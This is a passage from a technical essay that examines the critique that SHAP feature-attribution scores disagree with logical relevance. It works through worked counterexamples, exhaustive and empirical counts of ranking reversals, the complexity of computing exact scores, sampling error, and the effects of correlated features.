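The proof works for any two such rules. Suppose the switch is on the lenient rule and the output is 0. Any set of features that guarantees a 0 under the lenient rule also guarantees it under the strict one, so the guarantee never depends on the switch, and the switch is irrelevant. But knowing that the lenient rule applies raises the expected output for at least one set of features and lowers it for none, so the switch's score must be positive.

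For a relevant feature with a score of zero, the switch chooses between two copies of the same rule that use separate features. In the smallest case, a candidate sits two exams, and a third feature determines which of them counts. The candidate has passed both, and the second one counts. Passing the second exam guarantees success if one also knows that it is the one that counts, so the switch is relevant. Its score is nevertheless zero:

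| Exam results already known | Expected output before | After learning that the second exam counts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| first | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| second | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same weight, so they cancel. The first exam has a SHAP score of 1/8, although it doesn't count, and the second has a score of 3/8. In larger examples, every set of features has a mirror image in which the two copies trade places. The switch has opposite effects on a set and its mirror image, so the total is always zero. A score of zero is easier to defend here than in the regression tree, because the candidate passed both exams and changing the switch alone would not alter the result.

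Huang and Marques-Silva combine the two constructions to obtain models in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. The smallest has four features, with scores of −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0. The third feature is irrelevant and the fourth is relevant.

The most serious of these faults puts an irrelevant feature at the top of the ranking. The construction works like an alarm that sounds if it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors has failed. Suppose the alarm is on and silent, with all three sensors working. The working sensors are enough to guarantee the silence. The switch is irrelevant, because the alarm would also be silent if it were off.

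When nothing is known about the sensors, the chance that exactly one of them has failed is 3/8. Learning that the alarm is switched on then raises the chance that it sounds from 3/16 to 3/8, an increase of 3/16. The increase is 1/4 if one sensor is known to work, 1/4 if two are, and zero if all three are. Each of the four cases has a total weight of 1/4, so the switch scores 11/64, or about 0.17. The scores must add up to the output minus the average, which is 0 − 3/16 = −3/16, so the three sensors split the remaining −23/64 and get about −0.12 each.

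The fault gets worse as the model grows. With k sensors, the proof gives the switch a score of

(1 − (k + 2)/2^(k+1)) / (k + 1).

With ten sensors, the irrelevant switch scores about 0.090 and each sensor scores about −0.0095. The switch's score is more than nine times as large, in absolute value, as that of any relevant feature.

The sign of the switch's score means that, on average, the switch pushed towards an alarm and so against the actual prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva warn against concluding from this that the feature would help to change the prediction. The alarm is already switched on, so only a change in the sensors can make it sound.

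Létoffé and colleagues add that each of these faults occurs equally for predictions of 0 and of 1. Swapping a classifier's two outputs reverses the sign of every score but changes neither its size nor which features are relevant. These results show only that a model with any given number of features can have the faults, not that they are common in models trained on real data.

### Two causes

Létoffé and colleagues blame the characteristic function for these faults. More specifically, critics in this line of work say the faults arise because the calculation depends on the sizes of the outputs and because it includes every set of fixed features, even sets that don't guarantee the prediction.

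Recoding the outputs, with 1 for any output equal to the prediction and 0 for any other, separates the two causes. In the college example, this removes the first cause and makes the two trees identical, because it no longer matters whether a student without honours takes up three activities or seven. Honours status scores 1/2 in both trees, and household and field score zero. In the two-feature regression tree, x1 likewise scores 1/2 and x2 scores zero. In these examples, the fault came entirely from the sizes of outputs elsewhere in the model.

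Recoding the outputs does not fix the scores in the loan example, since the outputs are already 0 and 1 and at most the signs of the scores would change. The problem here comes from the second cause. The guarantor's score of 1/12 comes from two sets of features, the empty set and the set containing only collateral. Neither set fixes the applicant's income, and when income is unknown, a guarantor improves the chance of a loan. Sets without income carry half of the total weight in the guarantor's score. But the bank knows that the applicant's income is too low, and with that income no guarantor would have made a difference.

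## Whether disagreement with relevance makes a ranking misleading

Nobody disputes the arithmetic behind these examples. The dispute is over whether a mismatch between scores and relevance deceives anyone. The logic-based papers call scores misleading when they disagree with relevance, but a ranking misleads in the ordinary sense only if it gives its reader a false belief about the model. To connect the two, the critics need an argument along these lines:

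1. People offer SHAP scores, and read them, as the importance of each feature for one particular prediction.
2. An irrelevant feature has no importance for the prediction, and a necessary feature has some.
3. In some models, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score while a necessary feature gets zero.
4. In those models, therefore, the ranking gives its reader a false belief.

In their October 2023 report, Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections to this argument, including some from comments on earlier papers. A search of preprints found no direct rebuttal, although SHAP's developers or users may have replied elsewhere. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on measuring how responsible each fact in a database is for a query's answer, accepts that the criticism has cast doubt on SHAP's theoretical guarantees, and it suggests other scores to address the drawbacks. The criticism has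 therefore persuaded some researchers in a neighbouring field, but that is weaker evidence than an independent check of each step of the argument.

### What the scores are supposed to measure

A defender of SHAP can reject the first step. By definition, a score is a feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the average output. In the first college tree, household makes no difference to an honours student, but it changes the output for arts students without honours from 4 activities to 7. Household therefore changes some expected outputs, so its score of 0.083 does not break the null-player axiom.

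Huang and Marques-Silva reply that the people who introduced the scores promised more than this. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statements that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero and that the contributions reflect any effect the features might have on the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did not formally define "influence" or "effect", so Huang and Marques-Silva give the words their ordinary meanings and conclude that the counterexamples disprove both statements.

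The disproof of the first statement is doubtful, because the statement paraphrases the null-player axiom and is true if "no influence" means no influence on the expected output for any set of fixed features. The case against the second statement is stronger. In the two-feature regression tree, x1 scores zero only because its two effects on the expected output cancel. Both are effects in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's own sense and in the everyday one, but the score reflects neither. A zero score for the deciding feature therefore contradicts what they wrote on any reading, whereas a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature contradicts it only if "influence" means influence on this one prediction.

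Critics sometimes make the first step of their argument stronger than it needs to be. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, write that a positive or negative score "indicates that the feature can contribute to changing the prediction", while zero indicates no contribution. On that interpretation, every nonzero score for an irrelevant feature is false, because no minimal change to the prediction involves an irrelevant feature. But the SHAP formula gives only an average shift in the expected output. Some users may well read a score in the stronger way, but a counterexample cannot show whether they do.

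### Whether irrelevant features are unimportant

The case for the second step rests on Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two explanations that account for the same result. One example in the *Inadequacy* paper has the same form as the rule with two exams, only one of which counts. Suppose a candidate fails the exam that counts and passes the other. The only abductive explanation of the overall failure consists of the failed exam and the fact that it is the one that counts. Huang and Marques-Silva see no reason to mention the passed exam, because those two facts already guarantee the result. The passed exam nevertheless has a SHAP score of 1/8, while the failed exam scores −3/8 and the fact that it counts scores −1/4.

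Occam's razor is a good reason to leave the passed exam out of a guarantee, but a weaker reason to deny the exam any importance. Someone who knew only that the candidate had passed it would be right to raise their estimate of the chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4. Similarly, the collateral of the applicant with too little income counted in her favour, and its small positive score reflects that. A loan officer might reasonably tell her that collateral normally helps, but her income was too low for it to matter.

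The same thing happens in a decision tree that other researchers had published for diagnosing meningitis, which Huang and Marques-Silva analysed in their October report. For one patient, age guarantees the prediction in combination with either vomiting or the zone where the patient lives. The four largest scores are:

| Feature | SHAP score | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.357 | yes |
| Petechiae (tiny red spots on the skin), absent | −0.143 | no |
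| Vomiting, absent | 0.045 | yes |
| Zone, rural | 0.045 | yes |

For another patient, the presence of petechiae guarantees the same prediction by itself, so it makes sense that their absence counts against it here. A doctor can learn this from the minus sign, but one who sees only the order by absolute value may conclude that the missing petechiae were the second most important reason for the prediction, when they were not a reason for it. The alarm's irrelevant switch could be misread in the same way, because its top-ranked score also counts against the prediction.

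This defence doesn't cover every irrelevant feature. Suppose a concert hall admits all members, and admits non-members if they have a ticket and no bag. A member arrives with a ticket and a bag. Her membership guarantees admission, and her ticket is irrelevant because, with the bag, it would not have got her in. If all eight combinations are equally likely, membership scores 5/12, the bag −1/12 and the ticket 1/24. The ticket therefore gets some credit, though small, for an admission to which it contributed nothing. This credit comes entirely from the case where neither her membership nor her bag is known.

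Critics of relevance can also ask why this definition should be the standard. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that it comes from logic-based abduction, where researchers have studied it since the 1990s. Some other definitions in that field take account of a user's preferences among hypotheses, which Huang and Marques-Silva set aside because Shapley values involve no such preferences. Another accepts only the explanations with the fewest members. They conclude that using this definition would not affect their case, because a feature that is irrelevant under their own definition is also irrelevant under this one.

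That is right for irrelevant features with nonzero scores, but not for relevant features with a score of zero. The patient with petechiae has four abductive explanations: petechiae alone, age with neck stiffness, age with vomiting, and age with zone, seizures and headache. Zone is relevant under Huang and Marques-Silva's definition, so its SHAP score of zero is wrong. If only the smallest explanation counts, zone is irrelevant and its score is correct, but age is also irrelevant, so its score of 0.117 is wrong. The scores disagree with relevance under both definitions, but which scores are wrong depends on the definition.

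Relevance also ignores how likely an input is and how large an effect is. Consider a model with 21 yes-or-no features that outputs 1 exactly when the first feature is yes. For an instance in which every feature is yes, only the first is relevant. Now suppose the model is the same except that it outputs 0 when the first feature is yes and the other twenty are all no. The first feature alone no longer guarantees the prediction, but it does together with any one of the others, so all twenty become relevant. Only one output in about two million has changed, at an input that differs from the instance in twenty features, and the SHAP scores barely change. Critics of SHAP object that outputs at inputs far from the instance reorder the features in the college example, but such outputs can also change which features are relevant.

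The other half of the second step is harder to dispute. If a feature guarantees the prediction by itself, and changing it alone would change the prediction, then it matters to that prediction in any ordinary sense. The critics' case is therefore strongest for models where SHAP gives such a feature a score of zero, or ranks it below features that make no difference to the prediction for that instance. For yes-or-no features that are merely relevant or irrelevant, reasonable people can disagree about whether the score is flawed.

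### Averages of class labels

Those strongest cases depend on the size of the model's outputs, which leaves the third step open to an objection. When the outputs are classes, the numbers may only be labels, in which case their average has no meaning.

The first example in the October report shows how much can depend on this. The model has three yes-or-no features. It outputs class 1 if feature 1 is yes. Otherwise it outputs class 3 if feature 3 is yes, class 2 if only feature 2 is yes, and class 0 if all three are no. In the instance, feature 1 is yes and the others are no, so feature 1 alone determines that the class is 1. Yet it ranks last. Exchanging the numbers of classes 1 and 3, without altering how the model sorts its inputs, puts it first:

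| | Numbers as published | Classes 1 and 3 exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −1/24 | 29/24 |
| Feature 2 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Feature 3 | −7/24 | −1/24 |

If the classes are, say, four departments to which a company forwards its mail, neither ranking is informative. The fault then lies in treating class labels as quantities, and a defender of SHAP can fairly say that nobody should do that.

The critics' own remedy for this problem is the recoding that left honours status with the only nonzero score in both college trees. It counts an output as 1 if it is similar to the prediction and as 0 otherwise. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), two outputs of a classifier are similar when they are the same class. The characteristic function then becomes

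v(S) = the probability that the output is similar to the prediction when the features in S have the instance's values.

Suppose the model gives this prediction exactly when one feature has its actual value, as in the college example. If a share p of all inputs gets this prediction, then v(S) is p for every set S without that feature and 1 for every set with it. The feature therefore adds 1 − p whenever it joins a set, and the other features add nothing.

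Marques-Silva presented this recoding in a July 2026 talk as "an initial compromise". He said that it removes the issues with non-Boolean classifiers but not those with Boolean classifiers, which have only two outputs. The first claim is too strong, because the recoding removes only the part of the problem that comes from the sizes of the outputs. Suppose the bank offers successful applicants either a small loan or a large one, so its model has three outputs. For a refused applicant, the recoding merges the two kinds of loan and brings back the original yes-or-no rule. An applicant with collateral and a guarantor but too little income still gets a score of −1/24 for collateral and −1/24 for the guarantor, though both features are irrelevant.

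Recoding can also help when the outputs are numerical quantities that it makes sense to average. In the first continuous model of Létoffé and colleagues, x1 scored 0 and x2 scored 1/2. For any threshold δ below 1/2, the output of this model is within δ of the prediction only if x1 is within δ of 1. With δ = 0.1, that is a tenth of all inputs, so x1 scores 0.9 and x2 scores 0. For the smooth polynomial with a = 1/3, a threshold of 0.01 gives x1 a score of about 0.89 and x2 about −0.01. The deciding feature ranks first again in both models, although x2 keeps a small score in the polynomial when, by the standard of relevance, it should have none.

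The objection about labels answers some counterexamples, but not those in which the outputs are quantities, such as the numbers of activities in the college story or the outputs of the regression models, which could be prices or risks. A defender could still recode these outputs, but the scores would lose information about the size of the prediction. The original scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, whereas the recoded scores add up to the probability that a random input would get a different output. For the patient with fever and cough, each symptom's recoded score is 3/8 whether the tree predicts a risk of 80 or 8, so the scores would not help somebody who uses SHAP to find out why a predicted risk is so high. Anyone using the recoding would also have to justify a choice of δ.

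### The "different question" objection

SHAP scores and relevance may measure different things, in which case a mismatch between them would not be a fault. Huang and Marques-Silva respond to this objection in their October report. They answer that a feature of paramount importance for a prediction can score zero while, in the same model, a feature that is useless for both explanations and adversarial examples has the largest absolute score. They say they would be mystified if the scores had some meaning that kept this information from misleading human decision-makers.

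There is such a meaning, though. Suppose someone reads the honours student's file one page at a time, in random order, and uses the first college tree to revise the expected number of activities after each page. The page about honours status lowers the estimate by 1/2 on average if it comes before the page about her field of study, and raises it by 1/2 if it comes after. Both orders are equally likely, so the average revision is zero. The page about her field lowers the estimate by 1/2 on average over all orders. The SHAP scores of 0 and −0.5 are therefore exactly the average revisions for honours status and field of study.

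However, the student probably wants to know why the model predicts one activity for her. Given her complete file, her honours status determines the prediction. She would take a ranking headed "importance for this prediction" to mean that honours status played no part, which is false. The same numbers would not mislead her under the heading "average revision of the estimate, over all orders in which one might learn the facts". The objection therefore successfully defends the mathematics, but only if the people who present the scores stop describing them as the importance of each feature for the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva have a stronger case when they point out that the scores' advocates have described them in much that way.

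### How much a counterexample proves

Some critics of the logic-based work wanted evidence from models that people use. Huang and Marques-Silva added published decision trees and models built from public data sets, but they also rejected the demand, arguing that one counterexample is enough to show that a theory is unsound. They responded similarly to the suggestion that a version of the scores that treats missing features differently might do better. Their initial experiments with one such version suggested that it had more faults, although they gave no figures.

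One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, such as the guarantee that Lundberg and colleagues gave in 2018, but not to show that the ranking on a particular doctor's screen is misleading. Huang and Marques-Silva shift the burden of proof by arguing that, if the scores are sometimes safe, future work should identify the families of classifiers for which they provably do not mislead. They describe this as an open research topic.

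A limited guarantee of that kind is easy to prove for models with two possible outputs and yes-or-no features, when all combinations of feature values are equally likely. If one feature guarantees the prediction by itself, no other feature can have a larger SHAP score in absolute value.

To see why, call the deciding feature d and any other feature j. Once d is fixed, fixing j changes nothing, so j can earn credit only from sets that lack d. Take a set S that contains neither of them. Let p be the probability of a different output when S is fixed, and q the probability when j is fixed as well. Fixing d after S removes the whole probability p. Fixing j after S changes it by p − q, which cannot exceed p. It cannot be below −p either, because j has its actual value in half of the inputs that p covers, so q is at most 2p. Each set S carries the same weight for both features, and d earns further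 credit from the sets that contain j. The absolute score of j therefore never exceeds the score of d. (If the prediction is 0, the signs change but the sizes do not.)

The refused applicant with collateral and a guarantor is an example. Her insufficient income guarantees the refusal, so it necessarily comes first in the ranking. The same holds for a model with several classes or numerical outputs if its features are yes-or-no and one recodes the outputs first. It doesn't hold for the original scores of such a model, and the two-feature regression tree is a counterexample. It also doesn't hold for features that settle a prediction only in combination. For example, the alarm's three working sensors all rank below the irrelevant switch.

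## How often rankings disagree with relevance, and what estimation adds

The alarm's irrelevant switch ranks first, but that example was designed to fail, so it is no guide to how often rankings go wrong. In February 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva made a first measurement by checking every possible model with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. There are 65,536 such models, each with 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 instances. For each instance, they computed the exact SHAP scores, treating all inputs as equally likely, and worked out which features were relevant.

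### Every function of four features

The headline figures are shares of functions, and a function counts as affected if even one of its 16 instances is. The shares of instances are much lower:

| Fault | Functions with at least one affected instance | Affected instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | at most 55.8% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
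| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 5.5% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | between 0.1% and 1.9% |

The 10.0% is the share of instances (105,184) in which Huang and Marques-Silva found a reversal, meaning that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. Their raw count for the first fault, 781,696, is the number of irrelevant features with nonzero scores, not the number of instances. Only 585,472 instances contain an irrelevant feature. They contain 816,384 irrelevant features in total, about 96% of which have nonzero scores. Such totals can be worked out by hand, because relabelling yes and no reduces the million instances to 32,768 basic cases. Huang and Marques-Silva also count 43,008 relevant features with a score of zero, which looks too low. Counting by hand gives 67,712, spread over 57,728 instances, so the true share of functions with this fault is probably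 above 11.90% as well.

It is easy to see why irrelevant features almost always get some credit. With four yes-or-no features, the formula for a feature's score reduces to

(45d₀ + 11d₁ + 5d₂ + 3d₃)/192.

Here d₀ is the output for the instance minus the output when only this feature changes. The terms d₁, d₂ and d₃ add up the same difference over inputs in which one, two or three of the other features have also changed. For the alarm's switch, d₁ is 3 and the rest are zero, which gives 33/192, or 11/64. An irrelevant feature always has a d₀ of zero, but its score is zero only if d₁, d₂ and d₃ are all zero too. That rarely happens, so the 99.67% figure mostly reflects how seldom an average over all inputs is exactly zero, and it is weak evidence that anyone would be misled.

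Reversals matter more to someone reading a ranking. They occur in 10% of all instances, or in 18% of those that have an irrelevant feature to misrank. A function with at least one reversal has them in two or three of its 16 instances on average.

None of these shares carries over to larger models. Suppose a coin toss decides each output of a function of 20 yes-or-no features. With so many features, nearly every one belongs to some small set of changes that alters the output, so fewer than 5% of instances have any irrelevant feature. But the function has over a million instances, so at least one of them almost certainly has an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score. Huang and Marques-Silva write that their constructions for larger models "offer ample confidence" that the number of affected functions is significant, but many functions could be affected even if only a tiny share of predictions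 is.

### Trees trained on artificial data

Trained models differ from random functions. A decision tree, for example, tests only some features on each path, which can leave many others irrelevant. In the same February paper, Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public data sets and checked every possible input. The data sets are artificial puzzles with yes-or-no features, used to test learning algorithms.

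| Data set | Features | Instances with a reversal | Instances with an irrelevant feature near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 32.3% | 0% |

"Near the top" means among the first two features for the six-feature models and the first three for the others. The rates vary widely, and in three of the six models no reversals occurred near the top. For xd6, however, irrelevant features held at least two of the top three places in about a quarter of all instances. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the six models.

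One xd6 instance shows how irrelevant features can rank so high. Features 4 and 6 are "yes", the other seven are "no", and the prediction is "no". The exact scores rank feature 5 first, then features 6 and 4, which are both irrelevant, and then six relevant features. The same pattern appears under a simple rule that divides the nine features into three groups of three and outputs "yes" if all the features in at least one group are "yes". Under this rule, feature 5 scores −0.281, features 4 and 6 each score +0.076, and the remaining six each score −0.034.

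Guaranteeing a "no" requires a "no" from every group. In the middle group, only feature 5 can provide it. In each of the other groups, any one of the three features is enough, so the three share the credit. Features 4 and 6 bring the middle group closer to a "yes" and get credit for that, although their values make no difference once feature 5 is known. As with the missing petechiae, only the sign of their scores shows that they count against the prediction.

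### Published trees and decision diagrams

In their October 2023 report, Huang and Marques-Silva found reversals in 151 of 768 instances (19.7%) for the meningitis tree and in 82 of 486 (16.9%) for a textbook tree that sorts fruit into ripe and unripe. The totals include every possible input to each tree, and a combination of symptoms that no doctor has ever seen counts as much as a common one, so the percentages do not show how often reversals occur among actual patients.

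The size of a reversal also makes no difference to the count. For the patient whose petechiae guaranteed the prediction, the zone where he lives is relevant but scores zero, while his gender is irrelevant and scores 0.0004. That is enough to count as a reversal, but hardly anyone would draw a conclusion from it. The other patient described earlier is a more serious case, because his missing petechiae come second in the ranking, at −0.143, although they are irrelevant. (The October report calls neck stiffness relevant for him, but neither of the two explanations it lists includes neck stiffness.)

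The published numbers are enough to explain the petechiae score of −0.143. All nine scores add up to 0.28, so the tree must predict the disease for about 72% of possible inputs. For this patient, knowing age and either vomiting or zone is enough to guarantee the prediction. If one learns the features in random order, there is a 5/12 chance of learning such a combination before learning about the petechiae, in which case their absence changes nothing. In the other 7/12 of the orders, learning that they are absent lowers the expected output by about 0.24 on average. Multiplying this drop by 7/12 gives the score, apart from rounding.

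This result depends heavily on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely, which implies that half of all patients have petechiae. Because petechiae guarantee the prediction, the score for their absence is proportional to how common they are, provided the other features stay the same. If only one patient in ten had them, the score would be −0.029 instead of −0.143. The other scores would change too, but relevance would not, so more realistic frequencies could remove some reversals and create others. The 19.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often a doctor using this tree would see a reversal.

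The October report adds five decision diagrams, which work like trees except that different paths can rejoin. Huang and Marques-Silva built them from public data sets with six or eight features, and tested 200 randomly chosen instances of each, or all of them if there were fewer. In four of the diagrams, between 11.5% and 32% of the instances had a reversal. The fifth, built from records of patients recovering from surgery, had the highest rate, 22 of 66, or 33.3%. These instances come from data, but the scores average the model's outputs over all 4,860 combinations that the eight features allow. At least 98% of those outputs are guesses about patients who are not among the 66 records.

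Reversals occurred in all thirteen models built from data or taken from publications, so they are not limited to examples designed to produce them. But none of the thirteen has more than ten features, and all the scores were calculated assuming equally likely inputs. The results therefore don't reliably show how often reversals occur in the larger models that banks and hospitals use.

### Why exact scores are hard to compute

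The exact ranking is often unavailable for a large model, partly because there are so many sets of features and partly because finding the value of even one set can be hard. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who can compute all the scores can also compute the average. If the outputs are 0 and 1, we can tell from the average whether any input gives a 1. Determining this is NP-hard for models as flexible as neural networks, so no fast method is known for computing exact scores.

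Decision trees avoid the problem because of their structure. Scores add across games, so one can treat each leaf (the end of a path) as a separate game and sum the results. In each game, the value of a set of fixed features is the leaf's output times the probability of reaching the leaf. When the features are independent, that probability is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. A fixed feature contributes 1 if its value leads towards the leaf and 0 otherwise, while a free feature contributes the share of its values that lead towards the leaf. Sets with the same number of fixed features have the same weight, so one can group them by size instead of listing them.

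Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact scores for their trees with an algorithm that Arenas and colleagues published in 2021. It works for a broader family of logical circuits, in which the inputs to an AND never share a feature and at most one input to an OR is true at a time. These restrictions make it possible to find averages by multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR. Huang and Marques-Silva mention that Van den Broeck and colleagues had shown that an earlier algorithm for trees was unsound.

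For these circuits, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, but computing exact SHAP scores takes only polynomial time. If a score were zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, computing the scores would decide relevance in polynomial time. So unless every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, which few researchers believe, the scores must disagree with relevance for some of these circuits. This argument needs no counterexample, but it doesn't show how often they disagree or by how much.

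Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extended the list of models with fast exact algorithms. A tensor network represents a huge table of outputs as many small tables multiplied together. If the small tables form a single chain, called a tensor train, exact SHAP scores take polynomial time to compute. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Linear models, decision trees and combinations of trees can be rewritten as tensor trains, so the result covers them too. It also allows the features in the reference data to depend on one another.

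For neural networks, the result is more limited. Marzouk and colleagues consider binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values. Computing exact SHAP scores for these networks takes polynomial time if their width, the number of units in a layer, has a fixed limit. The problem remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed. Large networks in use today are typically wide, so this result is of little use for them.

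### How sampling changes a ranking

When exact scores are infeasible to compute, software estimates them. One simple method picks a random input from the reference data and a random order of the features. It then replaces the input's values with the instance's values, one feature at a time in that order, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's estimated score is its average change over many such draws. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

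The first college tree shows how this can reorder features. The honours student's exact scores are −0.5 for field of study, 0.083 for household and 0 for honours status. In a single draw, fixing honours status can change the output by anything from −6 to +1, with a standard deviation of 1.63. After 100 draws, the estimated honours score still has a standard error of 0.16, about twice the household score. Honours status would therefore outrank household in roughly six out of ten runs of 100 draws. Reducing two standard errors to 0.083 takes about 1,500 draws, even though the model has only twelve possible inputs.

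In this example, the error happens to favour the feature that decides the prediction. In general, sorting by absolute value favours features with noisy estimates, because an error in either direction makes a score near zero look larger. If a user repeats the calculation and gets a different order, the estimates are too noisy to rank the features reliably, but getting the same order shows only that the noise is small compared with the gaps between the scores.

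One can also guarantee part of a ranking in advance. In a model with outputs 0 and 1, every recorded change is −1, 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then applies. With n features,

(8/g²) × ln(2n/δ)

draws are enough to put every pair of features whose absolute scores differ by more than g in the right order, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the patient without petechiae, about 1,000 draws guarantee the top feature with 95% probability, and about 5,000 guarantee the top two. His scores for seizures and headache, −0.0029 and −0.002, are so close that the same guarantee for their order would take nearly 60 million draws. The bound is cautious, and fewer draws will often do. But the cost grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it makes sense to ask for a guarantee about the top few features and to treat the order of the rest as unknown.

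Such a guarantee covers only agreement with the exact scores. For this patient, drawing more samples would make it more certain that the absence of petechiae ranks second, even though that feature is irrelevant to the prediction.

### The SHAP tool against exact scores

Huang and Marques-Silva set out to check how well the SHAP tool matched exact scores. They used the six trees trained on artificial data and gave the tool inputs sampled uniformly from each model, so that both calculations used the same assumption. The tool never reproduced the exact scores, so they compared the rankings instead by counting the pairs of features that the tool put in the wrong order.

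| Model | Pairs of features | Instances | Same order as exact scores | At most 4 wrong pairs | At most 12 wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 15 | 64 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| mux6 | 15 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| 3of9 | 36 | 512 | 63 | 452 | 512 |
| xd6 | 36 | 512 | 0 | 64 | 434 |
| mof3710 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 944 |
| par5+5 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 301 | 1,016 |

The tool produced the exact order for only 113 of the 3,200 instances (3.53%), all from two of the models. In about 71% of instances, it got more than four pairs wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that the tool is a flawed way to measure importance by SHAP scores.

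The tool's rankings were seldom perfect, but they were much closer to the exact order than a random order would be. In 95% of the instances with nine or ten features, the tool put at most 12 pairs in the wrong order. A random order would get half the pairs wrong on average, which is 18 for nine features and 22.5 for ten. These counts do not fit Marques-Silva's claim that recent experiments had revealed "little to no correlation" between the tool's results and the exact scores. Marques-Silva made the claim in a July 2026 talk that also presented nuSHAP, a proposed replacement for the tool.

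Near-ties may also account for many of the errors, because a swap between two almost equal scores counts as much as any other. Under the rule that reproduces the xd6 ranking, six of the nine features share one score, and features 4 and 6 share another. If the trained tree is close to that rule, tiny differences determine the order of 16 of the 36 pairs. An estimate that was almost right for every feature would still put about eight of those pairs in the wrong order. The tool got between five and twelve pairs wrong in 370 of the 512 xd6 instances. Swaps between near-ties would hardly mislead a reader who saw the scores as well as the order, but a mistake about the top feature could.

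## How correlated features and reference data change the ranking

The exact scores so far all assume that the features are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Real features are rarely independent. People with high incomes, for example, tend to have more savings. When features are correlated, we have to choose whether the values filled in for the missing features should depend on the known ones. Each choice gives a different characteristic function, so a feature can have several exact SHAP scores for the same prediction.

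### Two ways to fill in missing features

The conditional score averages the model's output over inputs that share the instance's values for the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here f is the model, x is the instance and X is a random input from the reference data. The marginal score, which some authors call interventional, also keeps the instance's values for S, but draws the remaining values from the reference data without regard to S:

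v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

If S contains only an applicant's high income, the conditional version fills in the savings of people with high incomes, and the marginal version fills in the savings of anyone in the data. The two versions are equal when the features are independent. The misleading rankings in Huang and Marques-Silva's counterexamples arise even with independent features, so choosing a different version cannot correct them.

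Lundberg and Lee defined the conditional score, but their general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, fills in values as if the features were independent. It therefore estimates the marginal score, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a very simple example of the difference. A model has two yes-or-no features and outputs x1. In the data, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and both are 1 half of the time. For the instance (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

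| Features fixed at 1 | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, each feature adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so both score 1/4. In the marginal version, x1 scores 1/2 and x2 scores 0. The conditional version therefore gives x2 as much credit as x1, even though the model never uses x2.

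This is consistent with the null-player axiom, because learning x2 changes the conditional expected output. As Janzing and colleagues explain, the axiom applies to the characteristic function, but people who rely on it usually care about the model.

Which features are relevant also depends on which inputs count. If all four count, only x1 is relevant, but if only the two that can occur count, x2 is relevant too.

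### Credit for features the model never reads

A feature that the model doesn't use can even rank first. Suppose a model adds two independent features, x1 and x2, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The data also contain their total, x3, which is not used in the model. For the instance (1, 1, 2), the conditional SHAP scores are 1/2 for x1, 1/2 for x2 and 1 for x3. The total scores highest because it determines the output, while x1 or x2 alone gives only one of the two terms in the sum.

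Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) warn in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that conditional scores could lead an auditor to believe that a bank's model is sensitive to a prohibited feature, even if the model ignores it. They found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of the ten available features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the other seven also got nonzero conditional scores.

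The sign of a score can also be wrong. In another of their examples, the output is 100x + y, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising y always raises the output, yet the conditional score of y is about +16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). When y is 0, x must be 1, so the conditional score of y includes part of the large effect of x. The marginal scores of y at these two inputs are −2/3 and +1/3, which have the expected signs.

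Conditional scores also depend on which columns of a data set count as features. Kumar and colleagues show this with a redundant feature. Suppose a simplified loan rule approves applicants who have both sufficient income and collateral, and that the two are independent and each is present half of the time. For an applicant with both, income and collateral each score 3/8. Now suppose the bank's database records collateral in two identical columns, and the explanation includes both. Income's score rises to 5/12, and each collateral column scores 1/6. The bank makes the same decisions as before, but income now scores well above each collateral column instead of tying with collateral. Even the sum of the two collateral scores, 1/3, is less than the original 3/8.

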